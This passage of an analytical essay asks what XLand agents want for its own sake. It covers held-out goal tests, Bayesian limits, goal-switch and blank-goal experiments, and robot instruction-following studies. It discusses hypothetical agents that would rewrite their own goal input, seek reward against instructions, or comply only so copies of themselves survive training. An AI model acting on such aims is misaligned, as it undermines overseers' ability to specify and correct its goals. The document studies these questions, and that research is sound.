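With the fitted numbers, an agent trained on a red cross values a blue cross about 63 percent as much as the red cross (7.87/12.57) and a red diamond about 29 percent as much (3.66/12.57). The shared shape carries over about twice as much value as the shared colour.

On the data used to fit it, the model predicted the preferred outcome in 87.7 percent of cases, again excluding near-ties. A version that used only the last stage of training was right in 77.3 percent, so the earlier history matters. A version that used both stages but ignored their order was right in 87.1 percent, which suggests that order has a small effect overall, though it is visible when goals share a feature.

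These results come from one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, and each agent was trained with a single random seed. These limits could matter because, in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments, changing the seed alone could reverse an agent's preference, and most agents followed colour, whereas Brown and Young's tended to follow shape. Averages over many training histories are therefore safer evidence than any one agent's preferences.

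No single object earned reward throughout XLand training, so we have less reason to expect strong leftover preferences of this kind. But XLand's scores would not reveal weak ones. Suppose an agent slightly prefers purple objects and acts on this only when two ways of meeting its goal are equally good. It would score as well as an agent without the preference. Brown and Young found such preferences by offering choices to which no goal applied, whereas XLand's held-out test always gives the agent a goal.

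### What varied in XLand and what stayed fixed

The same reasoning applies to how much XLand's test can show. Stooke and colleagues designed the environment to vary widely but deliberately kept some features consistent, and both the variation and the consistency carry over from training to testing.

| Part of the task | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| World | Layout, lighting, object positions and sizes, starting positions, gadgets | Physics, controls, how gadgets work, the set of building blocks |
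| Goals | Which predicates count, how they combine, what the other players' goals are | The stock of predicates and the codes for them |
| Co-players | Their policies, from standing still to skilled play | The agent never observes their goals |
| Goal input | Its content | It is always present, always true and always identical to the rewarded predicate |

The last entry needs qualifying because, in the self reward-play of the first two generations, the agent earned reward when the predicate in the goal input became true or false, not for as long as it stayed true.

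Success on held-out goals is therefore evidence about the middle column only. If Shah's model is applied to the goal input itself, the relevant feature is whether the input matches the reward, and it did throughout. The model gives no reason to expect any particular behaviour when the two don't match.

No score on XLand's 11,746 test tasks, however high, could show whether an agent aims to satisfy whatever the goal input specifies or to bring about whatever the task rewards. The two aims have the same optimal policies in every XLand task scored by the ordinary reward, so there are no distinguishing levels in the test set or in the last three generations of training. Adding more worlds or goals with that reward, or having a perfect adversary choose among these tasks, would not produce any.

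## Which terminal goals fit an agent that does what its goal input says

An XLand agent that succeeds on a goal it has never met could be pursuing any of several things for its own sake. It might want the particular state of affairs that the goal describes, or want its instructions carried out whatever they are, or want reward. The held-out test can't tell these apart, for reasons that come down to three premises:

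1. The reward is one fixed function, R(s, g), which equals 1 if state s satisfies goal g and 0 otherwise.
2. In training and in the held-out test alike, the goal input g names the condition that the task pays for.
3. If two aims rank all possible courses of action identically in such cases, neither the training reward nor a test score can favour one of them over the other.

It follows that any two aims that coincide whenever the goal input is correct pass the test equally well.

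Stooke and colleagues write a separate reward function for each goal, which makes XLand look like a vast collection of objectives. But the agent observes the goal, so the whole collection is equivalent to one objective with an extra input. A pocket calculator that adds two numbers it has never added before is still doing addition. In the same way, an agent that satisfies a new goal may be applying the one thing it has learned to a new value of g. (The self reward-play of the first two generations used a different rule, but that rule was also the same for every goal.)

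The second premise held throughout XLand. The third holds because training scores what an agent does, not why, as in Hubinger and colleagues' lamp example.

### Five candidate aims

An agent pursues something for its own sake if it would keep pursuing it even when that thing no longer led to anything else the agent wants. Two different aims can therefore produce the same behavior in every XLand task.

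Let g₀ be the goal that the agent receives at the start of an episode, gₜ the goal that its input shows at time step t, and cₜ the condition that the task actually pays for at that step. At least five accounts of the agent are then possible:

- Adoption: the agent takes the goal it receives as an end for the episode. If the goal is to have the sphere near the pyramid, it wants the sphere near the pyramid. It maximizes Σ R(sₜ, g₀).
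- Input satisfaction: the agent wants whatever its goal input says to be true. The sphere matters only while the input mentions it. The agent maximizes Σ R(sₜ, gₜ).
- Reward seeking: the agent wants the reward and treats the goal input as information about what brings it. It maximizes Σ R(sₜ, cₜ).
- Compliance for another aim: the agent wants something else entirely and satisfies the supplied goals because doing so serves that aim. For example, an agent that wanted copies of itself to survive training would have a reason to score well.
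- Conditioned behaviour: the agent has no terminal goal. Training has left it with many responses to combinations of goal codes and observations, and no ranking of outcomes lies behind them.

Five shoppers with the same list could buy the same things for different reasons, and you couldn't tell from their bags which shopper had which reason. One wants the food, one wants every item ticked off, one wants to be paid for the errand, one hopes to stay in an aunt's will, and one walks the usual route around the shop out of habit.

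In XLand, g₀ = gₜ = cₜ at every step, so the sums for adoption, input satisfaction and reward seeking are equal in every episode, however well or badly the agent plays. Compliance matches these three only as long as doing well on the tests is the best way to serve the hidden aim, and conditioned behaviour does so only as far as the learned responses cover the situations in the tests.

None of the five accounts implies that training has made any particular XLand goal a lasting terminal goal for the agent. Even on the adoption account, the agent stops wanting the sphere near the pyramid when the episode ends, and keeps only a readiness to take on the next goal.

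The design of the network also complicates adoption. The goal isn't an input to the agent's memory, and the network reads it afresh at every time step. An agent built this way would find it hard to hold on to g₀ after the input had changed. It could still adopt goals one step at a time, wanting at step t that the current goal gₜ should hold from then on:

Σₖ≥ₜ R(sₖ, gₜ)

Such an agent would switch goals if someone else changed its input, as XLand agents can, but it would have no reason to change the input on its own. An agent that wants its input satisfied might well have one.

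### A false goal, a blank one and an easier one

The accounts predict different behavior when the goal input can be wrong, missing or changed. The predictions below assume that the agent understands how the altered task works.

| Account | The input is false and the agent can tell | The input is blank | The agent can swap its goal for an easier one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Pursues the supplied goal | Has no end to pursue | Declines |
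| Input satisfaction | Pursues the supplied goal | Has nothing to satisfy | Swaps |
| Reward seeking | Pursues whatever pays | Looks for what pays | Swaps only if the reward changes too |
| Compliance for another aim | Does whatever serves the other aim | Does whatever serves the other aim | Does whatever serves the other aim |
| Conditioned behaviour | Probably responds to the input as usual | Depends on its learned responses | Swaps only if a learned response leads there |

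Suppose the goal input is "be near the yellow sphere", but the task rewards being near the black pyramid. If nothing reveals the error, a reward seeker goes to the sphere, like agents with the other terminal goals, because the input is its best information about what is rewarded. A false input can distinguish a reward seeker from the others only if the agent has some evidence that the input is false. An XLand agent doesn't observe its reward, which would be the most obvious evidence.

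Shah and colleagues describe a different DeepMind agent that did have such evidence, because its observations included its past reward. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode, and during training it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following the bot and accumulated negative reward, although standing still or moving at random would usually have given it a reward of 0 or 1.

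The bot's path acted much like a goal input here, since in training it had always shown how to earn reward. The result counts against the idea that this agent was a competent reward seeker. The agent may have had the goal of following the bot or just a habit of doing so, and the result fits both. The agent may also never have learned to use the reward reading as a warning, since following the bot had always worked.

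A blank input could mean a goal with no options, which by the usual conventions is never true, or a goal with one option that contains no predicates, which is always true. The agent can't affect R in either case, so adoption and input satisfaction give it no reason to act. A reward seeker might still try states that were often rewarded in training, in case the task rewards something that isn't in the input.

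Purposeful activity after a blank input could also come from a hidden aim or a leftover routine. Brown and Young's maze agents had fairly consistent preferences among objects that no training goal had covered. Inactivity could mean either that the agent has nothing to aim for or that the unfamiliar input has disrupted its behaviour.

The accounts differ most clearly when the agent has a chance to swap goals. In a 900-step episode, for example, the supplied goal might take 600 steps to achieve and then stay true for the remaining 300. A switch could replace it with an easy goal. Using the switch would take 50 steps and achieving the easy goal another 10, leaving 840 steps. The switch might change both the goal input and the condition that earns reward, or only the input.

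| What the agent maximizes | Leaves the switch alone | Swaps, and the reward changes too | Swaps, and only the input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps on which the original goal holds (adoption) | 300 | 250 at most | 250 at most |
| Steps on which the current input holds (input satisfaction) | 300 | 840 | 840 |
| Steps that pay (reward seeking) | 300 | 840 | 250 at most |

The figure of 250 applies if the agent uses the switch and then works on the original goal anyway. An agent that has adopted the goal therefore gains nothing from swapping. An agent that wants its input satisfied gains whether or not the reward also changes, while a reward seeker gains only if it does.

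But an agent that ignored the switch in this test might simply not understand it. Nothing in XLand lets an agent change its goal input, so training never gave it a reason to learn what such a switch does. An agent that used the switch only when the reward changed along with the input would be much stronger evidence, because none of adoption, input satisfaction or ignorance predicts that pattern.

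### Goals as information about reward

In 2021, a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI alignment, found the results in DeepMind's XLand announcement very impressive. The commenter welcomed the goal descriptions as a step towards agents that flexibly follow human instructions. But the agents seemed to the commenter to be using the instructions only as information about how to get reward, so the commenter concluded that the approach wouldn't produce corrigible agents, meaning agents that accept correction from people.

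The commenter also proposed a remedy based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which one agent tries to serve another whose reward it doesn't know. Each ordinary XLand agent would get assistants that see its goal description but have to infer its true reward from its behaviour. Such an assistant would treat instructions as evidence about what somebody else wants.

The comment describes training correctly. Reward shaped how the network responds to each goal code, and the codes were useful because they indicated what would be rewarded. If the comment is read as saying that the trained agent wants reward, though, XLand's results don't support that over the alternatives.

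A goal input can carry information about reward without the agent wanting reward. A paper at the LaReL Workshop on language and reinforcement learning distinguishes instructions, which specify part of a policy, from descriptions, which provide information about the reward function. By that standard, an XLand goal is a description, because it specifies which states are rewarded and leaves the choice of actions to the agent. But this classification covers only the input, and an agent that receives a description of the reward function can still adopt the described state as a terminal goal.

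The way the goal enters the network gives some reason to doubt that the agent weighs it as evidence. A commenter on *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, a forum summary of the XLand paper, accepts that the agent receives goals but not that they come in language, since language implies more distance between words and the rest of a mind than this network has. The network's designers built a channel that carries the goal codes straight to the choice of action. An agent that weighs a message as evidence should be able to discount it when there is reason to distrust it, and the XLand agents were never trained to do that.

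### What ten passes do to the odds

Bayes' rule makes the limits of the held-out test exact. When a result comes in, the odds between two hypotheses change by the ratio of the probabilities that they gave to that result:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(result | A) / P(result | B)

Suppose each of the five accounts predicts that the agent will pass any given held-out task with a probability of 95 percent. A policy that has only memorized its training games might pass 30 percent of the time, through luck or because some tasks resemble old ones. The agent then passes ten independent tasks. For any two of the five accounts, the ratio is (0.95/0.95)¹⁰ = 1, so their odds stay exactly where they were. For the memorizing policy against any one of them, it is

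(0.30/0.95)¹⁰ ≈ 0.00001

The odds in favour of memorization fall by a factor of about 100,000. The table applies this to a set of invented starting probabilities.

| Account | Before the test | Chance of passing each task | After ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned behaviour | 20% | 95% | 40% |
| Adoption | 10% | 95% | 20% |
| Input satisfaction | 10% | 95% | 20% |
| Reward seeking | 8% | 95% | 16% |
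| Compliance for another aim | 2% | 95% | 4% |
| Memorizing policy | 50% | 30% | 0.001% |

The test supports adoption in the sense that it doubles adoption's probability. But it also doubles the probability of every rival that follows the goal input, and all of the gain comes from the sharp drop in the probability of the memorizing policy. Someone who thought reward seeking was ten times as likely as adoption before the test would still think so afterward.

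The accounts might predict different success rates, because an agent that has to work out what earns reward could be slightly slower than one that acts on the goal directly. If one account predicted 95 percent and another 94 percent, passing ten tasks would change the odds between them by a factor of only 1.11. If the true rate were 95 percent, it would take about 2,500 independent tasks, on average, to change the odds tenfold. XLand's test set has 11,746 tasks, although many of them share a game and a world. But nobody can derive a figure such as 94 percent from the statement that an agent wants reward. Success also depends on how well the agent sees, moves and plans, so a small gap in scores could easily come from differences in skill.

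A single case in which input satisfaction and reward seeking predict different behavior can shift the odds far more. Suppose the agent has a switch that it understands changes only its goal input. The chance that it will use the switch is 90 percent if its terminal goal is input satisfaction and 10 percent if it is reward seeking. If the agent uses the switch once, the odds favoring input satisfaction over reward seeking rise ninefold, from the table's 1.25 to 1 up to more than 11 to 1.

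The starting probabilities need another source, and the usual suggestion is simplicity. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post, suggests that training tends to find the goal that takes the fewest parameters to specify. In a space of three parameters, a goal that fixes one leaves a surface of solutions, which a search is more likely to hit than the line left by a goal that fixes two.

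The post presents this as an untested guess and notes that parameters encode policies, not goals. The distinction matters in XLand because one policy can fit all five accounts in every training situation, so any difference in simplicity must lie in the parts of the policy that training didn't exercise. A commenter on the post suspects that the order in which an agent learns things matters more than how simple they are.

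Simplicity gives some support to conditioned behaviour and to adoption one step at a time, because neither requires the agent to represent its goal input as something that could change, or its reward as separate from the goal. Compliance for another aim requires the most, since the agent must have that aim and understand why compliance serves it. These are reasons to assign different prior probabilities to the possibilities, and the scores on held-out goals don't strengthen them.

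### Do aims differ if behaviour never does?

One could object that an aim is only a way of describing behaviour, so five descriptions of the same behaviour describe the same aim. Shah and colleagues' definitions come close to this view. A train goal is any goal that fits a system's behaviour in training, and a test goal is any goal that fits its behaviour in testing, so a system can have several of each. In these terms, an XLand agent that does well on the held-out tasks has adoption, input satisfaction and reward seeking as both train goals and test goals.

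But the objection holds only if the accounts predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, not just in XLand. They predict different behaviour when a switch can change the agent's goal input. An agent can be disposed to change its goal input without ever having had the chance, just as glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

The objection is stronger when it concerns the line between conditioned behaviour and having a goal at all. Suppose an agent's learned responses let it overcome every new obstacle, decline every swap and act only to bring about the supplied goal. Saying that it had only responses and no goal would not change any prediction about its behaviour. The line is therefore partly a matter of degree. XLand agents fail some of the hand-written tasks, so they are well short of that extreme.

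### Is reliable instruction following enough?

Another reply to the whole argument is that an agent that reliably does what people ask is already aligned in the way that matters, because that is what people want from AI systems. This is fair for many uses. If the goal input is always correct and the agent can't influence it, the person supplying the goals doesn't need to know why the agent complies.

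The reply depends on these conditions lasting. An agent that wants its input satisfied will do what the input says until it can rewrite that input. A reward seeker will do so until reward and instructions diverge, and an agent with another aim will do so until something else serves that aim better. The held-out test includes none of these situations, so it measures reliability only in conditions where all five accounts predict that the agent will follow its input.

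Adoption has a weakness too. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that the reward functions people write often mix their terminal goals with their instrumental ones, because their beliefs about how to reach an end affect how they state it. Suppose someone wants to reach a high floor and tells an agent to keep a ramp against the wall. If a better route opens up, an agent that has taken the ramp's position as an end will still keep the ramp there. The agent that hoarded keys in Koch and colleagues' chest game made a similar mistake, although nobody had instructed it to collect keys.

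Following a goal exactly as stated differs from serving the person who stated it. This difference can't arise in XLand because a program generates the goals, and nobody has a further reason for wanting a goal like "the purple sphere near the pyramid" that the agent might fail to understand.

### Can an agent seek a reward that it never observes?

XLand agents don't observe their reward, which seems to rule out reward seeking as a terminal goal. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is the best-known argument that trained agents generally won't seek reward, and it also covers agents that could find out how they get their reward.

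Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without getting reward. The agent doesn't need to represent reward explicitly. He argues that reward mainly changes an agent through the learning algorithm, which makes the agent more likely to repeat the rewarded action in similar situations. This update doesn't automatically make the agent think about reward.

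In his main example, a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a can. While the robot does this, its network is probably processing information about the trash, the can and its own movements, so the updates strengthen its responses to those things. The robot may later discover that the button triggers the updates. But training has never strengthened thoughts about pressing the button, so the discovery gives the robot no motive to press it. If the robot cares about clearing up trash, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would gradually turn it into an agent that cares about the button. An XLand agent that has adopted its goal would have a similar reason to leave alone a switch that would change that goal.

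Training selects agents for high reward, but Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. In XLand, reward arrives exactly when the condition in the goal input is true, so selecting for reward also selects for satisfying the goal and favours neither as the agent's aim. This removes one argument for reward seeking but doesn't support adoption.

Turner argues that reward is unlikely to be an agent's main aim because he expects the agent to value things that go along with reward, such as cleared-up trash, before it has any concept of reward. He allows that broad training might have the opposite effect, because thoughts about reward would help in every task, while each task-specific habit would help in only a few. XLand's training is broad in this sense, but aiming to make the condition in the goal input true also helps in every XLand task. That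 aim seems easier to learn than aiming for reward, because an agent can work towards it using what it observes at each step.

In 2023, Turner also added a note limiting the argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from the rewards its actions bring, without learning a model of the environment. XLand's training is similar in the relevant way, since it evaluates actions by whether they turned out better than the critic's prediction. Turner had not analysed systems that start as language models. Unlike XLand's agents, these systems learn about rewards from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

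*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on LessWrong, reports that the writer gwern disagreed with Turner more broadly, arguing that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Some of the disagreement may come from two uses of the word "goal". The forum post *Two notions of a goal* separates target states from success metrics, and notes that after training stops, an agent only chooses actions. Reward was plainly XLand's success metric during training, but that doesn't settle whether the trained agents also came to aim for it.

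The fact that XLand agents don't observe reward doesn't settle which terminal goals fit them. People can work for outcomes they will never observe, such as the welfare of grandchildren born after their deaths. An XLand agent can also work out its reward without observing it, because the reward depends only on the goal input and the current state, and the agent sees the goal and part of the state. Its network also estimates future reward, and those estimates influence its actions.

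In XLand, a prediction of future reward is also a prediction of how long the supplied goal will hold, so the estimates fit adoption and input satisfaction as well as they fit reward seeking. The agent doesn't observe reward, so it can't notice when reward and the goal input disagree. This makes a reward seeker harder to recognize but doesn't rule one out.

### Can so small a network have terminal goals?

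An outside estimate put the XLand agent's network at about 3.5 million parameters. One might think that a network this small has only learned which movements go with which goal codes, and that it makes little sense to attribute terminal goals to it.

This is persuasive for some of the five accounts. To comply for the sake of another aim, an agent would need to know that its scores have consequences beyond the current episode. XLand agents observe nothing that refers to training or copying, and every episode ends after 900 steps, so they are very unlikely to have such an aim. Full reward seeking is also demanding if it requires a concept of reward separate from the supplied goal, because the two were never separate in the agent's experience.

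But anyone who makes this objection has accepted one of the five accounts, conditioned behaviour. On that account, the agent has no terminal goal, so its success on held-out goals can't reveal one. The size of the network may justify this conclusion, but the test scores don't, since they would be just as high if the agent had adopted the goals it was given.

The same test would be no more informative with a larger network. A more capable agent could understand its goal input as something that people control, or know that its scores affect what happens to it later. Input satisfaction and compliance for another aim would then be more plausible explanations than they are for XLand's agents, but both would still predict success on every held-out goal.

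## What happens when the given goal is changed, left incomplete or removed

Testing agents on more held-out goals can't distinguish between the five accounts of what an XLand agent wants, but researchers can learn more by interfering with the goal input. Stooke and colleagues changed the goal partway through an episode and also watched what their agents did when the goal left a choice open. Other groups have given blank or contradictory instructions to robots that take goals in words.

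### A new goal partway through the episode

In training, an XLand agent had the same goal throughout each episode. To test what happens when the goal changes partway through, Stooke and colleagues took 500 tasks from the test set, each with a single-predicate goal, and lengthened the episode from 900 steps to 1,350. The agent had one goal for the first 450 steps, which weren't scored. The researchers then replaced that goal with another and scored the agent on the new one over the remaining 900 steps. The co-players stood still throughout, so in effect the agent played alone.

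For comparison, the same agent also ran with its memory wiped when the goal changed, as if it were starting a fresh episode with the new goal. It scored almost exactly the same whether or not its memory was wiped.

This rules out an agent that keeps pursuing its first goal, since such an agent would satisfy the new one only by accident. Even an agent that spent only another 90 steps on the old goal would have 810 left for the new one, and could lose up to a tenth of the maximum return. The averages could still hide a small effect of the old goal, though. The agent that kept its memory had already had 450 steps to explore the world, which should have given it a head start, and a small gain from that may have offset a small loss from pursuing the old goal.

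The result counts only against the original form of adoption, in which the agent takes the first goal as its end for the whole episode. The switch is compatible with the step-by-step version of adoption and with the other four accounts.

This test also couldn't have distinguished wanting reward from wanting to satisfy the input goal, because the agent doesn't observe its reward. Whether the researchers rewarded the new goal or the old one after changing the input, the agent would have acted the same way, and only their record of its score would have differed.

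The result also follows partly from how DeepMind built the network. The recurrent memory never receives the goal, so it held no copy of the old goal to compete with the new one. If the memory had received the goal, the agent could have stored it at the first step and ignored the input from then on, and nothing in training would have discouraged this. Such an agent could have done just as well on every held-out task and then failed completely when the goal changed. The switch experiment therefore shows, as the held-out test doesn't, that the agent keeps reading its goal, although the network's design left it little opportunity to do otherwise.

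The goals in this experiment were also so simple that the agent had very probably met both in training, and the new element was the change from one to the other. Two such goals need not conflict, since an agent can stand next to the black cube while still holding the purple sphere.

### Choices that the goal leaves open

When an agent has two equally good ways to satisfy an XLand goal, the goal doesn't specify which to take. If training has given the agent preferences of its own, they could show up in these choices.

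Stooke and colleagues looked for such preferences in 13 copies of the fifth-generation agent, saved at successive points in its training. They played each copy against every copy, including itself, and ran each of the 169 pairings in 1,000 worlds. The copies had never trained against one another, because their co-players in training came from earlier generations.

In one game, an agent was rewarded for putting either of two spheres on a target floor, while the other player was rewarded for putting one of them on a different floor. Both spheres were equally far from the target floor, so the only reason to prefer the uncontested sphere was to stay out of the other player's way. Agents see only their own goals, so they had to infer from the other player's behaviour which sphere it needed. Copies of the agent saved later in training avoided the conflict more often, although this didn't necessarily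 raise their average return in this game. Early copies didn't avoid it, and they earned less as their opponents became better trained.

Another game was a version of Chicken, a game theory problem in which each side wants the other to give way and both do badly if neither does. Agents playing against a copy of themselves cooperated more as training went on. Against a copy from very early in training, they were more inclined to dominate. Stooke and colleagues suggest that this is because cooperation only works if both players are capable of it.

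These results, like the agents' other habits, look more like heuristics that paid off in training than signs of a learned liking for peace. For example, an agent tags any player holding an object that matters to its goal, whatever that player is trying to do, and tagging removes the player from the world for three seconds. An opponent may well take back a contested sphere, so leaving the sphere alone would save reward in many training games, and the habit could carry over to a game where it makes no difference.

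However, a habit that persists where it brings no reward could also be an instrumental goal that has become a terminal one, as with the agent that hoarded keys. The experiment can't settle this because avoiding conflict didn't reduce the agent's reward. It would help to move the uncontested sphere further away, so that each extra step delays the reward by a step. Suppose a fight over the nearer sphere loses the agent 40 steps' worth of reward on average. An agent that avoids conflict only for the sake of its supplied goal should then accept a detour of up to 40 steps, while one that also cares about avoiding conflict should accept a longer one. Agents misjudge these losses, so a 50-step detour would be weak evidence, but a regular detour of 300 steps would be hard to explain as a useful heuristic.

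The agents also behave in a characteristic way when they are stuck. In one task, the agent had to get near a purple pyramid on a higher floor in a world without a ramp, a kind of world the training generator never produces. It moved around the raised block for a while, then started throwing objects about. About five seconds into the episode, a slab landed partly on the upper floor. The agent froze the slab with its gadget and used it as a ramp to reach the pyramid.

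Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been looking for a ramp hidden under the objects, or that it may have a general habit of moving objects around when it doesn't know what to do. The agent failed other tasks in which it had to build several ramps, which fits such a habit better than a deliberate plan to build a ramp.

Whichever is right, the throwing seems to be a means to the supplied goal. In the cube puzzle described earlier, the agent stopped moving the cubes once it had met its goal. An agent that valued moving things for its own sake would have kept going. The habit may be left over from self reward-play, and an observer could mistake it for a hidden aim in a test with a blank goal.

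### When the surroundings act as a second goal input

XLand's goal language can express every goal that the agents were rewarded for. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) studied a simple environment in which explicit conditioning could specify only some of the possible goals. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, often with no apparent reason for choosing one over another. They tentatively suggest that subtle features of the environment determine which goal the agent pursues. They call this implicit goal conditioning because the features have the same effect as an explicit goal input, though nobody intended them to.

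The proposal can be written as a function. Let g be the goal input and e the features of the agent's surroundings. The goal that the agent actually pursues is then

goal pursued = h(g, e)

If the input could specify a colour but not a shape, for example, an agent told to go to something red might choose a red cross in narrow corridors and a red diamond in open rooms. It would have no fixed preference between crosses and diamonds, but a researcher who tested it only in corridors would conclude that it prefers crosses.

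This is a hypothesis with limited support so far. The NeurIPS 2023 workshop that accepted the work, *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, capped final reports at four pages. Brown and Young's later maze experiments also show that such choices can be fairly predictable. Still, the hypothesis highlights that most talk of what an agent "really" wants assumes the answer stays the same across situations.

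XLand varies worlds and games independently, so training pushes h to follow g and ignore e wherever g determines which option is better. It puts much less pressure on h where g leaves two options equally good, and none where g is blank, because no training episode had a blank goal. An XLand agent with its goal removed might therefore pursue different things in different worlds, so finding that it fetches spheres in one room would not show that fetching spheres had always been its goal.

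### Robots with blank and contradictory instructions

The most direct tests of removing or contradicting a goal come from robotics, where they are run on vision-language-action models. These are policies that take in camera images and an instruction in words, and output a robot's movements. They mostly learn by copying demonstrations rather than from reward, so the tests are evidence about whether a policy uses its goal input, not whether it seeks reward.

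Many of the tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. LIBERO has four suites, which differ in what changes from task to task (*When Does Language Matter?*, 2026). The Spatial suite varies the layout of the objects, the Object suite varies which objects are present, and the Goal suite varies only what the robot has to do. The Long suite varies all three in longer tasks.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of disturbance. Rewriting the instructions in richer and more complex language lowered success rates by 25.3 percentage points on average, the second smallest drop of the seven. The drop varied widely between models. OpenVLA fell from 76.5 to 26.8 percent, while a fine-tuned relative, OpenVLA-OFT, fell only from 97.1 to 81.5 percent. Some of the rewordings replaced key words with common-sense descriptions, but these hardly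 affected OpenVLA-OFT, so it wasn't simply picking out familiar words.

Either understanding language well or ignoring it could make a model this steady. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object suite. They report a significant drop only on the Long suite. The lack of a reported drop on the Goal suite is surprising, because without an instruction nothing indicates which of that suite's tasks the robot should do.

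*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar test, with results closer to what one would expect. The test replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". The table gives the success rates of the robot policy π0 with and without an add-on called residual affordance steering.

| LIBERO suite | What differs between tasks | π0 | π0 with the add-on |
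|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Layout | 29.2% | 79.0% |
| Object | Objects present | 43.4% | 96.2% |
| Goal | Only the goal | 2.2% | 5.4% |
| Long | Objects, layout and goal | 30.2% | 69.4% |

A policy that succeeds in 96.2 percent of trials without an instruction must be inferring the task from the scene. Even a near-perfect score on the Object suite is therefore no evidence that a robot follows instructions.

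The Goal suite has ten tasks in one scene. When the command is always empty, the robot can't match its behaviour to the task, so on average a task it completes will be the right one a tenth of the time. If it completes at most one task per trial, a success rate of 2.2 percent means that it completed one of the ten in only about 22 percent of trials (0.022 × 10). Without an instruction, π0 mostly failed to complete any task, rather than defaulting to a particular one.

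Contradictory instructions are more informative because they test whether the robot follows the goal it is given or something else. In scenes from the suite where the problem seemed worst, Fei and colleagues changed the target to another object already present, so that "pick up the alphabet soup" became "pick up the tomato sauce". Success dropped nearly to zero, and the robots still tended to carry out the original task.

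The robots' success also dropped sharply when the researchers moved the target object, but adding distracting objects made little difference for several models. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had memorized positions. A robot like this may have learned to reach for a place on the table rather than for the soup, much as the CoinRun agent had learned to go right.

In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) found that whether a policy follows a contradictory instruction depends on whether the scene's layout also identifies the task. In a scene where only the instruction identifies the task, their policy did the instructed task in 97 percent of trials. In scenes where the layout also identifies it, a policy with the same architecture did so in none of the trials. A single policy trained on both kinds of scene scored 98 and 0 percent, so the difference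 doesn't come from using two policies.

The outcome also depends on how a model was trained. π0.5, from another family of policies, obeyed the swapped instruction in 28 percent of the same episodes and completed neither task in 42 percent. In the remaining 30 percent or so, it presumably did the task that the layout suggested. Failure at both tasks was the most common result, so the 28 percent figure alone doesn't show how often the robot did the task that the layout suggested.

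Xie and Alanwar also tried the reverse. While fine-tuning a policy that already used language, they added a visual tag that identified the task in every training frame. Although the tag was perfectly reliable, the policy never learned to use it, because it could already fit the data using the instruction.

XLand agents are like the policy that scored 97 percent, since only the goal input identifies their task. The robots' failures are therefore no reason to suspect that XLand agents ignore their goals. The unlearned tag is more relevant, because XLand agents never needed a second source of information about what earns reward. The robot result suggests that they would not have learned to use one even if their world had contained it. This makes it somewhat less likely that they weigh the goal input against other evidence, as a capable reward seeker would.

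### What a decisive experiment would need

An experiment to separate the remaining accounts must give an XLand-type agent a false goal input that it can recognize as false. The experimenter could put a lamp in the world that lights up whenever the agent earns reward. If the input is "near the yellow sphere" but the lamp lights up only near the black pyramid, a reward seeker that understands the lamp should go to the pyramid, while an agent that wants its input satisfied should stay by the sphere.

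Teaching the agent what the lamp means is the hard part. If the lamp and the input always agree in training, the lamp is redundant and the agent may never learn to use it, just as Xie and Alanwar's policy did not learn to use its tag. If they sometimes disagree, training rewards the agent for following the lamp over its input, and the test then measures the effect of that training.

Incomplete goals are a compromise between the two. Suppose a training task rewards the agent for being near the yellow sphere while holding a certain object, but the input mentions only the sphere. The agent can find the right object by trying several and watching the lamp. This gives it a reason to learn what the lamp means, but it is never rewarded for going against its input. The lamp and the input would first conflict in the test.

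Even this training might make the agent want lit lamps. The researchers could vary the share of incomplete goals and check whether the agents' choices in the test change with it. If agents follow the lamp only when that share is high, the training is the likely cause. An agent that goes to the pyramid might want lamplight instead of reward, and finding out would take a further test.

Testing whether an agent keeps a goal after the input is removed requires a different network from XLand's, one whose memory receives the goal. The researchers could let the agent bring the sphere to the pyramid, blank the goal input, and have a co-player take the sphere away. An agent that had adopted the goal for the episode would bring the sphere back, but an agent that only wanted to satisfy its input would have no reason to. If an agent with XLand's own network didn't bring the sphere back, that might just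 mean it had no way to remember the goal.

Each of these tests needs more than the score on the supplied goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* also measured how well agents did by the proxy goal, and how well they did on levels where the proxy and the true goal agree. Its key-collecting game had no obvious proxy score, so the researchers counted the keys an agent was carrying. Levels where the two goals differ had at most three chests within reach, so an agent with more than three keys was collecting more than it needed. XLand's simulator can check every predicate at every step, so it is easy to record how long each candidate condition held, whether or not the input named it.

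An agent that satisfies none of the candidate aims has probably lost its competence, so its behaviour is poor evidence about its aims. When Shah and colleagues turned their sphere-visiting agent's observations upside down, it got stuck in one place and did nothing coherent. A blank or false goal input could have the same effect on an agent that has never seen one. The experiment therefore needs control tasks where the inputs are equally unfamiliar but every candidate aim calls for the same behaviour. If the agent fails those too, the unfamiliar input is the cause.

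One trained agent would not be enough either. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that about 1 in 500 agents was an outlier in how it learned to solve the same task. Researchers would have to train about 1,500 agents for a 95 percent chance of including at least one such outlier (1 − (499/500)¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). XLand's own agents trained for so long that an experiment on that scale would need a much smaller imitation of XLand that takes less compute.

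## What probing found inside XLand agents, and inside agents given no goal

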